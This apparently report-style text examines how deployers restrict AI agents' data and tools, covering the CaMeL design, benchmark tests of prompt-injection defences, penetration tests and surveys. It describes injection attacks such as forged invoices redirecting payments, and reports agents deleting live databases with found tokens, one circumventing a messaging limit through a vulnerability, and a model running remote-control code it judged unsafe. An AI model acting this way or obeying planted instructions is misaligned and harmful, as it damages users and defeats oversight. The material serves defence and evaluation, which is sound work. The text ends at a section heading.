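Deployers withhold data by keeping credentials outside the agent's environment, giving it access to only some of the company's files, and hiding personal details from the model. These methods don't work when the agent needs the sensitive data to do its job. For those cases, designs such as Google DeepMind's CaMeL let the agent use the data but stop untrusted text from deciding where it goes. CaMeL has blocked nearly every attack in published tests, but it fails many ordinary tasks that an unprotected agent completes.

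### Passwords and keys

Credentials are the easiest data to withhold, because an agent can use the access they give without reading them. Cowork's virtual machine gets a single-session token with narrower permissions instead of the user's own credentials. According to Anthropic, revoking the token doesn't affect the user's own login.

Many companies are less careful. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* draws on six months of attacks by the company's security testers on a range of AI agents. Readable secrets were a common reason the attacks succeeded. Developers often store a key in an environment variable, which is reasonable when only their own code runs on the machine, but an agent that can run commands there can read the variable too. The testers also found keys in code repositories and saved command histories.

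Even when egress rules stopped the testers from sending a credential out directly, the testers could often prompt the agent to display it in the chat window. Some agents held one employee's credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network. NVIDIA recommends restricting who can talk to an agent, and storing secrets in a separate manager that releases each one only to the process that needs it.

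### Folders and search results

The simplest way to limit access to files on one computer is to confine the model to a folder that the user picks, as in Cowork. A company's administrators can also restrict which folders employees may pick. The software has to work out where a file path leads before checking whether it is permitted, because a shortcut inside a permitted folder can point outside it. The limit protects only what is outside the folder, so a sales manager who shares an entire documents folder withholds very little.

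Companies more often connect an agent to a search system that covers many people's documents. The system finds passages relevant to the request and adds them to the text the model reads. If the search runs with full access, a warehouse worker's question about holiday pay might bring up a colleague's salary, and only the model's instructions would discourage it from repeating the figure. A safer system stores a list of permitted readers with each passage and, before the model sees anything, removes the passages the user is not allowed to open.

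Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who books a restaurant table for six and adds, as a supposed dietary preference, a request for all the allergies that earlier customers have recorded. If the search returns only the records of the customer making the booking, the model has no one else's allergies to list.

The filter repeats any mistakes in the permissions it relies on. If someone accidentally leaves a payroll spreadsheet open to all staff, every employee's agent can read it too, and will probably find it faster than a person would.

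### Masking personal details

Masking software might replace a customer's name with "Customer 1" or a realistic dummy name before the model reads the text. If the software keeps a private record of which placeholder stands for whom, it can put the real details back into the finished answer.

This works when the task doesn't depend on the hidden detail. The furniture retailer's agent can write a polite apology to Customer 1, but it can't check whether a courier delivers to an address it can't see. A developer whose agent handled bank transactions told Lee and colleagues in an interview that customers may need to see a sensitive detail, such as a transaction number, to finish their task.

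Masking also depends on software recognising every personal detail, including misspelled names and account numbers in unusual formats. Even if the software removes every name, a complaint that mentions a small village and a rare illness could identify the customer to anyone who lives nearby.

### Staff rules and provider contracts

Employees can also give company data to a model the company never deployed by pasting it into a public chatbot. Some employers ban this, but a ban doesn't stop an employee who forgets it or decides that one spreadsheet won't matter. Companies can enforce part of the ban by blocking chatbot websites on work computers, though employees can still photograph a screen or retype a paragraph on a private phone. Providing an approved chatbot removes much of the reason to break the ban.

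Many deployers let a model read sensitive data and rely on a contract with the model's provider, as did one healthcare team that Pan and colleagues interviewed. These contracts typically govern whether the provider may train models on the data, how long it may keep the data, and what it must do after a breach of its own systems. If the provider breaks these terms, the customer can sue.

The contract doesn't bind a stranger who emails the agent. If the retailer's agent obeys a planted instruction and sends a customer's address to a thief, the provider may still have kept every promise it made, because it processed the text without storing or reusing it. The company therefore needs to limit what the agent can reach even with a contract in place, and it still needs the contract if its data passes through the provider's servers.

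### When the data is the reason for the product

Data is the hardest thing to withhold from an agent because the agent often needs it to be useful. The retailer's support agent would still be useful without the tool for cancelling orders, but much less useful without customer records. In Pan and colleagues' survey, most of the deployed agents with known data sources retrieve confidential information.

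It is also hard to predict which records a task will need. A developer can usually list the actions a support agent should take, but the answer to a complaint might be in an old email, a delivery note or a colleague's comment on the account. Giving the agent access to all of them is easier than predicting which it will need. Twelve of the 35 developers in Lee and colleagues' study described a trade-off between the agent's performance and safeguards such as limits on data.

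The support agent also needs the other two parts of the lethal trifecta, so the remaining option is to give it all three but keep the untrusted text from influencing what it does with the data.

### Splitting the agent into two models

In April 2023 Willison proposed an agent made of two language models. The planner (Willison's "privileged" model) takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives text from outside. The reader (the "quarantined" model) processes the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software carries results between them. When the reader summarises an email, the software stores the summary under a name such as "summary 1". The planner can then instruct the software to show summary 1 to the user without receiving its text. An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary but can't make the planner call a tool.

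Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare this design with several relatives. The table covers the four that deal most directly with untrusted documents.

| Design | What it does | What an attacker can still do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change what goes into an action, such as the body of an email | The agent can't choose its next step from what it finds |
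| One reader per document | A separate model reads each file and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own file misclassified | The task has to split neatly by document |
| Two models | The planner handles the reader's results without seeing them | Corrupt a result, or hide private data in a draft | The planner may struggle to plan without seeing the material |
| Program first | The model writes a program that calls tools and readers | Change the data the program handles | The program has to anticipate what the tools return |

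They expected the plan-first and two-model designs to make an email and calendar assistant only slightly less useful, because a stranger's email shouldn't determine the assistant's actions anyway. Their argument is reasonable, but they based it on case studies and didn't measure the loss of usefulness, which later tests found to be much larger than they expected.

CaMeL's developers also found a security flaw in the two-model design, which Willison (2025) accepts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly plans to find the address, fetch the document and send it. But the reader takes the address from the notes, so an attacker who can write in them can make it return a different address.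 The agent then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

### How CaMeL handles an emailed invoice

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes this by keeping track of where every piece of data came from. Suppose an accounts clerk at the retailer asks the agent to pay the invoice that a courier company emailed yesterday. The agent would work through the request as follows:

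1. The planner reads the clerk's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. The program finds the email, extracts an account number and an amount, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the email without showing it to the planner.
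3. The interpreter gives the email to the reader, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. Here it returns an account number and an amount.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to both values. The label records which sources a value came from and who may read it. Anything the program calculates from a labelled value inherits the label, so if the program adds tax to the amount, the total still counts as coming from the email.
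5. Before the payment, the interpreter runs the company's rule for the payment tool. The rule examines the account number, the amount and their labels, and either allows the payment or refuses it.

Suppose the email is a forgery, and hidden text tells the agent to pay a different account and to forward the retailer's customer list. The second instruction has no effect, because nothing in the clerk's request called for a forwarding step, so the planner didn't put one in the program. The first may cause the reader to return the thief's account number, but the number's label shows that it came from an email. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rule that would stop the payment. It forbids sending money when either the recipient or the amount derives from untrusted data.

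But so does every legitimate payment of this kind, because real invoices also arrive by email. The program could take the courier's account number from the retailer's own list of suppliers, and the rule could accept emailed amounts of up to £500. A forger could then overcharge the retailer by a few hundred pounds, but the money would go to the courier. For larger amounts, the rule could require the clerk to confirm.

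The list of permitted readers protects confidential data in a similar way. If only the retailer's staff may read a customer record, the rule for sending email can block any message that contains part of the record and has an outside recipient.

Somebody has to write and maintain these rules for every tool. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence against prompt injection that doesn't simply add more AI, but he doubts that ordinary users can manage security policies and worries about approval fatigue. He also points out a privacy benefit. Because reading is easier than planning, a company could run a small reader on its own computers and rent only the planner, whose provider would then never receive the documents.

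### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work, with attacks planted in the material that the agent reads. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's original score as 67% of tasks completed. This score is hard to judge alone because unprotected agents also fail some of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that five unprotected models completed between 23% and 89% of the tasks.

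Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested teams in which every agent uses CaMeL, but without label rules. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the rules off and then on. *SecureClaw* (2026) presents a rival system and includes a run of CaMeL on the full benchmark. *SPA* (2026) describes another agent that plans before it reads, and tests it with and without label rules.

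| Test | Comparison | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | No protection, then CaMeL without rules | 21.6 percentage points fewer with CaMeL | 12.9%, then 0.2% |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL without rules, then with them | Fell by about half, to 18 of 48 | A few, then none |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL only | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |
| *SPA* | Its own agent without rules, then with them | 53.0%, then 29.0% | 0.4%, then 0.0% |

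These percentages come from different models and set-ups, and the task figure from Peters-Gill and colleagues comes from a separate benchmark of professional tasks. The gap between the original 67% and the 30% in *SecureClaw* may be partly due to the difficulty of running someone else's system well. Still, usefulness drops substantially in every comparison in the table.

Some of the loss occurs because CaMeL's planner has to write code for tool output it hasn't seen, while an ordinary agent can look at the output before deciding how to handle it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the exact output format to every tool before the agents performed reasonably. The loss was smaller for stronger models, averaging 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

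The label rules have even greater drawbacks, and in these tests they seem to add little security because separating the planner from the reader already stops most of the attacks. Of the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking section, Garby and colleagues count 97 in which the attack needs an action that the plan would never contain. The labels are meant for the other 47, in which the attacker can succeed by changing the data in a planned action. An attacker who knew how the agent worked would concentrate on those, so the rules probably matter more than they appear to in the benchmark.

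It is unclear whether a company with a strong model needs this protection. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL meant the model completed fewer tasks with no measurable gain in security. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from that score, because the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with attacks that adapt to the defence. One filter that had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced completed tasks the most on four of the five models. Its resistance makes sense, because rewording an email doesn't change the fact that it came from outside.

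### What the labels can't stop

Labels don't help when the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, and the attack replaces the bill with a fraudulent one. The agent would have to notice that the bill looks suspicious, which depends on what the text means rather than where it came from. The CaMeL paper excludes this case from what the system is meant to prevent.

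Open-ended requests can undo the separation between planner and reader. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests, the task was to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planner wrote a program that would carry out whichever action the file named. With the label rules off, this let the attacker choose the action. Open-ended requests are also riskier for unprotected agents. Ma and colleagues found that fixed attacks against GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, compared with 43.3% when the user specified everything.

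CaMeL also trusts whatever the user types, so its planner would have accepted the instructions that the employee pasted in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise. A strict enough rule about credentials might still have stopped the theft. CaMeL does not check what the agent tells people, either. Tallam and Miller describe a document that contains an instruction to forward it to an outside address. The agent may repeat the instruction in its summary, and a busy employee may follow it.

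Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking can miss information that a program reveals by leaving something unchanged. If the program alters a value only when an account balance is low, an unaltered value shows that the balance is high, but no label connects that value to the account. They also found that the software that restarts a program after a refusal can gradually leak a secret through the pattern of refusals. Computer scientists have known about the first kind of leak since the 1970s, but it is easy to overlook in a new system.

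### Successors in 2026

CaMeL protects one agent, but companies increasingly use several that pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent reads a database of job applicants, another sends messages and a third directs them. Each used CaMeL without label rules. The user wanted to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to send a copy to an outside address, and the directing agent included it in its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything in those instructions as a request from its user and sent the copy.

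The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives the agents one channel for instructions and a separate one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains output from a tool. None of the 949 attacks tested on each of five models succeeded, and the agents' task completion rate was only about three percentage points lower than with ordinary CaMeL.

Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness. CaMeL checks its rules only when the program reaches each action. If a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeL may run a long analysis before detecting that the plan includes no approval. CaMeLoT examines every path through the program before running any of it. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path back to the planner for a new plan. Examining every path requires simplifying loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

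Other researchers have tried to recover the lost usefulness. *SecureClaw* keeps the ordinary loop in which the agent sees each result before choosing its next step. It completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, compared with 29 for CaMeL, but let a few attacks through. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) also drops the split between planner and reader. It relies on a programming language that rejects code that would send protected data to the wrong place, and completes roughly as many tasks as CaMeL.

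Rules about data don't always make an agent less useful. In *Environment Steering* (2026), the rules raised the average task success of five models on AgentDojo by 12.7% while reducing successful attacks by 23.7%. The exception was Kimi K2.5, which was already nearly perfect. The rules blocked some of its safe actions.

Garby and colleagues went furthest in proving that the labels work. They designed a small programming language for agents and used a computer proof checker to verify that labelled data can't influence anything it shouldn't, except whether a program finishes and anything covered by an exception the program openly declares. Their agent's planner can declare an exception by marking a value from an untrusted source as trusted. With this option, the agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its rules on. The attack succeeded in two of 1,296 attempts, and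 in both the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified. Without the option, those attacks fail, but the agent can't pay a genuine bill from a file.

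## How well do the restrictions prevent harm?

Restrictions reliably stop the actions they rule out, but nobody has measured how much harm they prevent in ordinary use. The strongest evidence comes from controlled tests that run the same attacks with and without a restriction. Penetration tests and incident reports cover real systems, but they mostly describe agents that had too much access. Surveys are the weakest evidence, partly because the companies that pay for them tend to sell products meant to fix the problems being surveyed.

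### Choosing the tools before reading anything

*AgentDojo* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, tested one of the earliest of these restrictions, a tool filter. Before the model reads any outside text, it picks the tools it expects to need for the user's request and loses access to the rest. With GPT-4o, the filter cut the attack success rate from about 48% to 7.5%. It worked so well largely because many of the users' tasks only required the agent to read something, such as emails, while the attacker needed it to send or change something.

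In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) rescored the benchmark's published runs on 76 of its 97 tasks. The table compares the filter with three model-layer defences.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Marking outside text with delimiters | 40.2% | 69.7% |
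| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| A classifier that looks for injections | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The classifier stopped nearly as many attacks as the tool filter, but it also made the agent fail many ordinary tasks. The filter did not measurably reduce the agent's completion rate on those tasks, although the margin of error on that rate is about ten percentage points either way.

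*PromptArmor* (2025), a paper that proposes a competing defence, reports a much worse result for the same filter. The attack success rate was 0.79%, but the agent completed only 18.8% of tasks while under attack, compared with 56.1% in the runs that Shavit rescored. The filter may have withheld too many tools, which would block the user's tasks as well as the attacks.

The benchmark makes some tasks impossible under attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted attack overwrites the bill's details, which no defence can recover. This flaw lowers every defence's score, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between the two runs.

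Shavit, who works for the security company Silverfort, also tested a stricter design. A model turns the user's request into a plan that lists the permitted tools and, if the request specifies them, details such as the recipient. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the plan. Enforcing only the tool list cut attack success to 9.6%, but it blocked 16.2% of harmless tasks, mostly because the plan left out a tool the task needed.

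Shavit then let the agent freely use any tool that only reads the user's own data. Fetching web pages was the only kind of reading that had to stay restricted, since a web address can carry stolen data out. Allowing the other reads reduced the share of blocked tasks to 8.8% and let no additional attacks reach a harmful step, because nearly all of the attacks caused harm by writing or sending something. Checking details such as the recipient reduced attack success to 4.3%, but the software then flagged or blocked something in a quarter of the harmless tasks.

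Shavit got these figures by replaying old logs and working out which calls the rules would have refused. Shavit assumed that a refused agent gives up, but a real agent might find another way to do the harm or finish the task. The figures therefore probably overstate both how much harm the rules prevent and how much useful work they block.

The logs also come from a 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Shavit tested GPT-5.2 live without any defence, none of 20 attacks succeeded, so there was nothing for a restriction to prevent. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. But models have clearly improved without restrictions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs that broke a safety or security requirement from 52% to 20% on the τ²-Bench benchmark. Testing old attacks on new models therefore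 can't show whether restrictions are still worth having.

Goel's small experiment with GPT-5.1 compares withholding data with filtering text. In one scenario, the agent ran commands on a machine whose environment variables held secrets, and it leaked them in all ten runs. After Goel removed the secrets, it leaked nothing in ten runs and still completed every task. In another scenario, a filter meant to remove planted instructions from project files reduced leaks only from nine runs in ten to five. Ten runs per condition is a very small sample, and Goel built the scenarios to make the risks appear, but the difference is plausible because the filter had to recognise each attack.

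### AgentBound against known attacks

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound, their system for running MCP servers in containers, on malicious servers. They wrote the first one to steal a key for logging in to other computers. Without a sandbox, it stole the key. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. With full restrictions, it couldn't open the key file.

They then ran 14 servers from two public collections of malicious or deliberately vulnerable servers. AgentBound completely stopped the attacks from eight, including two servers that secretly changed the web address they contacted. It failed against five. One was the time server that redirected cryptocurrency payments, and another let an attacker insert hostile commands into a database that the server had permission to use. The other three didn't need any forbidden file or connection. The last of the 14 combined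 several attacks, and AgentBound stopped only some of them.

Bühler and colleagues conclude that AgentBound prevents every attack on the computer's resources that exceeds the permitted bounds. This is nearly true by definition, because AgentBound enforces those bounds, but it confirms that the enforcement works. The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers wrote the permissions for ten of the 14 servers by hand during testing, and one tester approved what each server could access.

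AgentBound added at most about 0.4 seconds to a server's start-up time and less than a thousandth of a second to a typical operation. The researchers did not measure how often a benign server failed because it lacked a permission. Such failures would be a much bigger problem for most deployers than the delay.

### Attackers who know the limits

None of these tests included an attacker who planned around the restriction. Researchers have tested CaMeL against attacks that adapt to the defence, and it resisted them better than other defences did. Simpler restrictions have had much less scrutiny.

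Rewording an attack won't bring back a missing tool, so the attacker has to choose a goal that the remaining tools can achieve. In 17% of AgentDojo's test cases, the tools that the user's task needs are also enough for the attack. With the tool filter in place, attacks succeeded in 7.5% of all cases. If the filter stopped every attack outside that 17%, attacks within it succeeded about 44% of the time, which is close to the rate with no defence. The filter would then do little to stop an attacker who always chose such goals.

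AgentDojo also clears the agent's memory after each task. An assistant that handles many requests in one conversation could read a planted instruction during a harmless task and act on it later, when another request gives it the right tool. Some attackers don't need a tool. A hotel could plant text in its own listing so that the agent always recommends it, and removing the booking tool wouldn't prevent this.

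The furniture retailer can therefore infer little about its own risk from a low average score on a benchmark, because a support agent that can look up accounts and send emails already has the tools a data thief wants.

### Penetration tests of two agent systems

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on proprietary agent products. Most earlier research had covered open-source agents, and it was reasonable to expect commercial products with formal security reviews to be more secure.

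One product was an assistant that diagnoses bugs in GitHub projects. When a project's owner tags a bug report, the assistant reads it, inspects the code and proposes a fix. The testers had the product's source code and an isolated copy of the system. They tested it both as an outsider who could only file bug reports and as a project owner who could also change the code.

The assistant's shell accepted only commands on an allowlist, and the developers had banned some of the riskier options for those commands. But several permitted commands could start other programs, so a malicious bug report could get the assistant to run any code on the machine that hosted it. Nothing limited outgoing traffic, so the testers then connected from the container to their own computer. From the container they could also reach cloud storage that held copies of other customers' projects.

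The assistant's developers had relied on two other safeguards. They treated a project owner's tag as consent to anything the agent did next, but the testers could hide instructions in a report where the owner wouldn't see them. The developers also trusted their existing cloud monitoring, which raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

The other product was a platform on which customers build and publish their own agents. It let those agents run unrestricted Python code, on the assumption that customers would add safeguards before real use. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the container, the model recognised that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The container did not restrict outbound network traffic, and it held security certificates and internal addresses. Some stored data persisted between sessions,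 so one customer might have been able to read another's.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted. They advise developers to run it in a sandbox under an account with few privileges, limit outgoing connections to approved addresses and remove secrets from the container. Access to each tool should depend on the user, the project and the sensitivity of the data, not just on a general role. They also recommend checking the agent's inputs and outputs and logging its reasoning and actions.

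These tests are good evidence that weak restrictions fail in professionally built products, but weaker evidence that the recommended restrictions work, because the paper reports no retesting after the fixes. A limit on outbound connections would probably have stopped the testers from connecting to their own computer, but they might have found another way to do damage from inside the container. Two products are also too few to represent the industry.

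The team later reviewed the February 2026 design of OpenClaw, a widely imitated open-source assistant. It had far more protections than the two products from 2025, including containers for many of its tools. But its main session still ran outside any sandbox by default, with all the user's privileges, so a hijacked agent could in theory turn off its own protections.

### Three deleted databases

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. According to Techzine, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it ran into a problem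 with its credentials.

In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a long-lived access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume, having decided that this was a reasonable step towards fixing something else. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project and one environment, but Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

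A token that worked only in the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, as long as the agent couldn't find one with broader access. Delaying the deletion would have prevented most of the damage. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but it deleted them immediately when the request came through its API. A week later, Railway (2026) announced that the 48-hour delay now covered API deletions too.

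Early reports overstated the loss. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Abdelwahab says the backups only appeared to be gone and the customer got all its data back. Railway keeps its own off-site copies for disaster recovery, whether or not a customer sets up backups.

The deletion on Replit during a code freeze in July 2025 is a simpler case. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out the product. The agent could still write to the live database during the freeze. Read-only access would have enforced the freeze, even without the separate development database that Replit added afterwards.

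TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes a third case. A developer named Grigorev was using Claude Code on cloud infrastructure that also ran DataTalks.Club's course platform. The agent mistakenly created duplicate resources and, while trying to clean them up, deleted the platform's live database. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours. Grigorev then switched on deletion protection, added backups in more places and began daily tests that they could be restored, but changed nothing about the agent. Deletion protection would have stopped this accident if the agent had been unable to switch it off.

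The clearest evidence of a limit reducing real damage is that PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered data an agent had deleted. In each case, this was possible because the agent had not destroyed every copy and the cloud provider could restore the data. A company can arrange the same protection by keeping backups under an account that the agent's credentials can't reach.

Once the details of an accident are known, it is easy to name a restriction that would have stopped it, but harder to be sure that the agent wouldn't have found another route. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software engineering agents, one participant described an agent that was at first blocked by a limit on broadcasting messages. It spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a vulnerability and sent the message anyway. In another participant's case, an agent started several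 thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. A sandbox confined to the project folder would have prevented the deletion without relying on those instructions. The study recommends enforcing high-risk limits outside the prompt, advice that 80.8% of practitioners rated effective, though nobody measured its results.

All three database cases are accidental deletions, probably because deletions are easier to notice than theft. A missing database can halt a business within minutes, but a company may never find out that a thief copied its customer list, because the original is still there.

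### What surveys of agent incidents count

Surveys suggest that agents often go beyond their permissions, but the numbers depend heavily on what counts as a violation. The most quoted figure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which surveyed 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

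According to the report, agents exceed their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes" at 53% of organisations. The press release, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), says only that 53% have had agents exceed their permissions. It also quotes Zenity's chief executive, who calls such violations routine for nine in ten organisations, presumably because only 8% of respondents chose "never". The violations could be a minor nuisance or a widespread failure, depending on whether the remaining 39% answered "rarely", "often" or "don't know".

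"Exceeding permissions" may also be less serious than it sounds. The Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that should only suggest suppliers but emails one to ask for a quote. The agent could do this only because someone had given it a way to send email, so its permissions covered the action even though its owners hadn't intended it. Many of these violations are therefore cases where nobody had set a restriction, and they provide little evidence of how often restrictions fail.

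The same survey found that 47% of organisations had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. In another Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey, the figure was 65%. According to The Paypers, the security company Token Security commissioned this second survey, which had 418 respondents in January 2026. Incidents may have become more common in the few months between the surveys, but different samples and definitions could easily produce the same gap.

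People can misjudge how well they have restricted their agents. In an Enterprise Management Associates survey for Cequence Security, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 94% of the 202 respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents least privilege. About 36% had caught a near-miss before it did material harm. That figure combines cases that a restriction stopped with those that an employee happened to spot, so it does not measure how often restrictions prevented harm.

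Only one of these surveys, by Teleport (2026), compares organisations with and without restrictions. Teleport, which sells access-control software, surveyed 205 security leaders and engineers. The main result, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, was an incident rate of 76% at organisations whose AI systems had too much access, compared with 17% at those with least privilege.

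The gap is large, but least privilege may not have caused it. A company that has just had an incident is more likely to discover that its agents had too much access, and to say so in a survey. Companies with tight permissions may also use fewer agents, or give them easier work. In Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. This may well be because companies that use a lot of AI are both more confident and more exposed. The same difference in use could account for part of the gap that Teleport attributes to permissions.

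### Why nobody has measured prevented harm

When a restriction works, there is often nothing to record. If a retailer never gives its agent a tool for changing customers' addresses, no log will show the thefts this prevented. An egress proxy does record the connections it blocks, but most of these may be harmless, such as a program checking for updates. Even when the proxy blocks a real attack, its records don't show how much the attacker would have taken.

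In a 2025 survey on cloud and AI security, 43% of organisations tracked how often incidents happened rather than prevention or resilience, according to THE Journal's *Hybrid and AI Expansion Outpacing Cloud Security* (2025). By that measure, a company whose restrictions stop ten attacks a year would record the same number of incidents as a company that nobody attacked.

Comparing restricted agents with unrestricted ones doesn't show how much harm the restrictions prevent, because the restricted ones tend to do easier work. An agent that drafts product descriptions will have fewer accidents than one that manages servers, even if both have suitable limits.

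The developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had no reliable way to tell which controls they needed, or whether the ones they chose were working after launch. Outsiders know even less, since Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 agents in their index disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Eight had known incidents or reported security concerns, including products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, the companies that published the most about safety. Popular products attract more researchers and reporters, so an agent with no reported problems may simply not have been examined.

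### A study that could settle it

A useful study would give the same agent the same tasks with broad and with narrow permissions, and count both the harm and the unfinished work. *AgentGuard* (2026) did this for 15 guardrails that its software had learned from past failures of coding agents, with reviewers comparing runs with and without them. In 129 cases the guardrails prevented an abnormal action, and in 100 of those the agent still did all the harmless work. The guardrails also had 32 adverse effects. Most were lost work, but in seven cases the guardrails led the agent to misbehave in a way it otherwise hadn't.

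The retailer could adapt this design to test permissions. It would build a copy of its systems with invented customers and assign each support request at random to an agent with broad access or one with narrow access, so that the restricted agent doesn't get the easier work. It would also test both agents with an older and a newer model to find out whether a more robust model makes the restrictions unnecessary.

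Ordinary requests would not be enough, because serious failures are rare. Suppose an agent with broad access does serious harm on one task in 10,000, and narrow access cuts this to one in 100,000. The study would need more than 100,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The retailer would therefore have to add tasks where mistakes are likely, such as one where a login fails and a powerful credential is within reach, and hire people to attack both versions. The attackers should know exactly which tools, addresses and records each version can reach, and be rewarded for any harm they cause, including harm that uses only permitted actions.

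Reviewers would rate the severity of each failure without knowing which version they were judging. They would also count the requests that the agent couldn't finish and passed to an employee, because the employee usually has broader access than the agent, and a thief who gets nothing from the restricted agent may try the employee next.

A test on invented customers would miss some of what happens in a real business. The retailer could follow it with a live trial that moves its support teams to narrower permissions in random order, a few each month. Comparing teams that had switched with those still waiting would show how much less work gets done under the restrictions. To measure harm prevented, the retailer could replay each refused action in the copy with the restrictions removed. Most of these actions would probably turn out to be honest requests or harmless mistakes, but counting the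 rest would directly measure how many harms the restrictions had prevented.

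## Where and why do the limits loosen?

Limits loosen mostly where they interrupt people's work or make an agent less useful. Human approval has weakened the most, and some companies now give agents much broader access than they did in 2025. Sandboxes and network limits have changed less, and some have become stricter.

### Why developers leave limits out

The drawbacks of a restriction are much easier to see than the harm it prevents. If the furniture retailer's support agent can't change delivery addresses, it has to pass every such request to an employee. The manager sees that extra work each week, so sooner or later someone will propose giving the agent a tool for changing addresses.

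Of the 35 IBM developers Lee and colleagues interviewed, 22 said that reducing risk raised engineering costs. These costs continue after launch because controls need updating as new attacks appear. Twelve developers said that reducing risk hurt performance, ten said the work competed with business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure. One said of the agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

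These counts cover every kind of control, so they don't measure resistance to capability stripping alone. They include using a second model to check the agent's work, which costs far more to run than a read-only database account. The developers were also mostly explaining why they postponed or avoided controls, not why they removed existing ones. But an agent's access can grow without anyone removing a limit if the team adds tools faster than it restricts them.

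Business pressure sometimes favours tighter limits, and a limit that customers ask for is easier to defend than one that only the security team wants. Eleven of the developers ranked risks partly by the legal or financial consequences of breaking regulations. Another prioritised keeping personal data away from outside tools because clients kept raising the issue.

### People stop reading approval prompts

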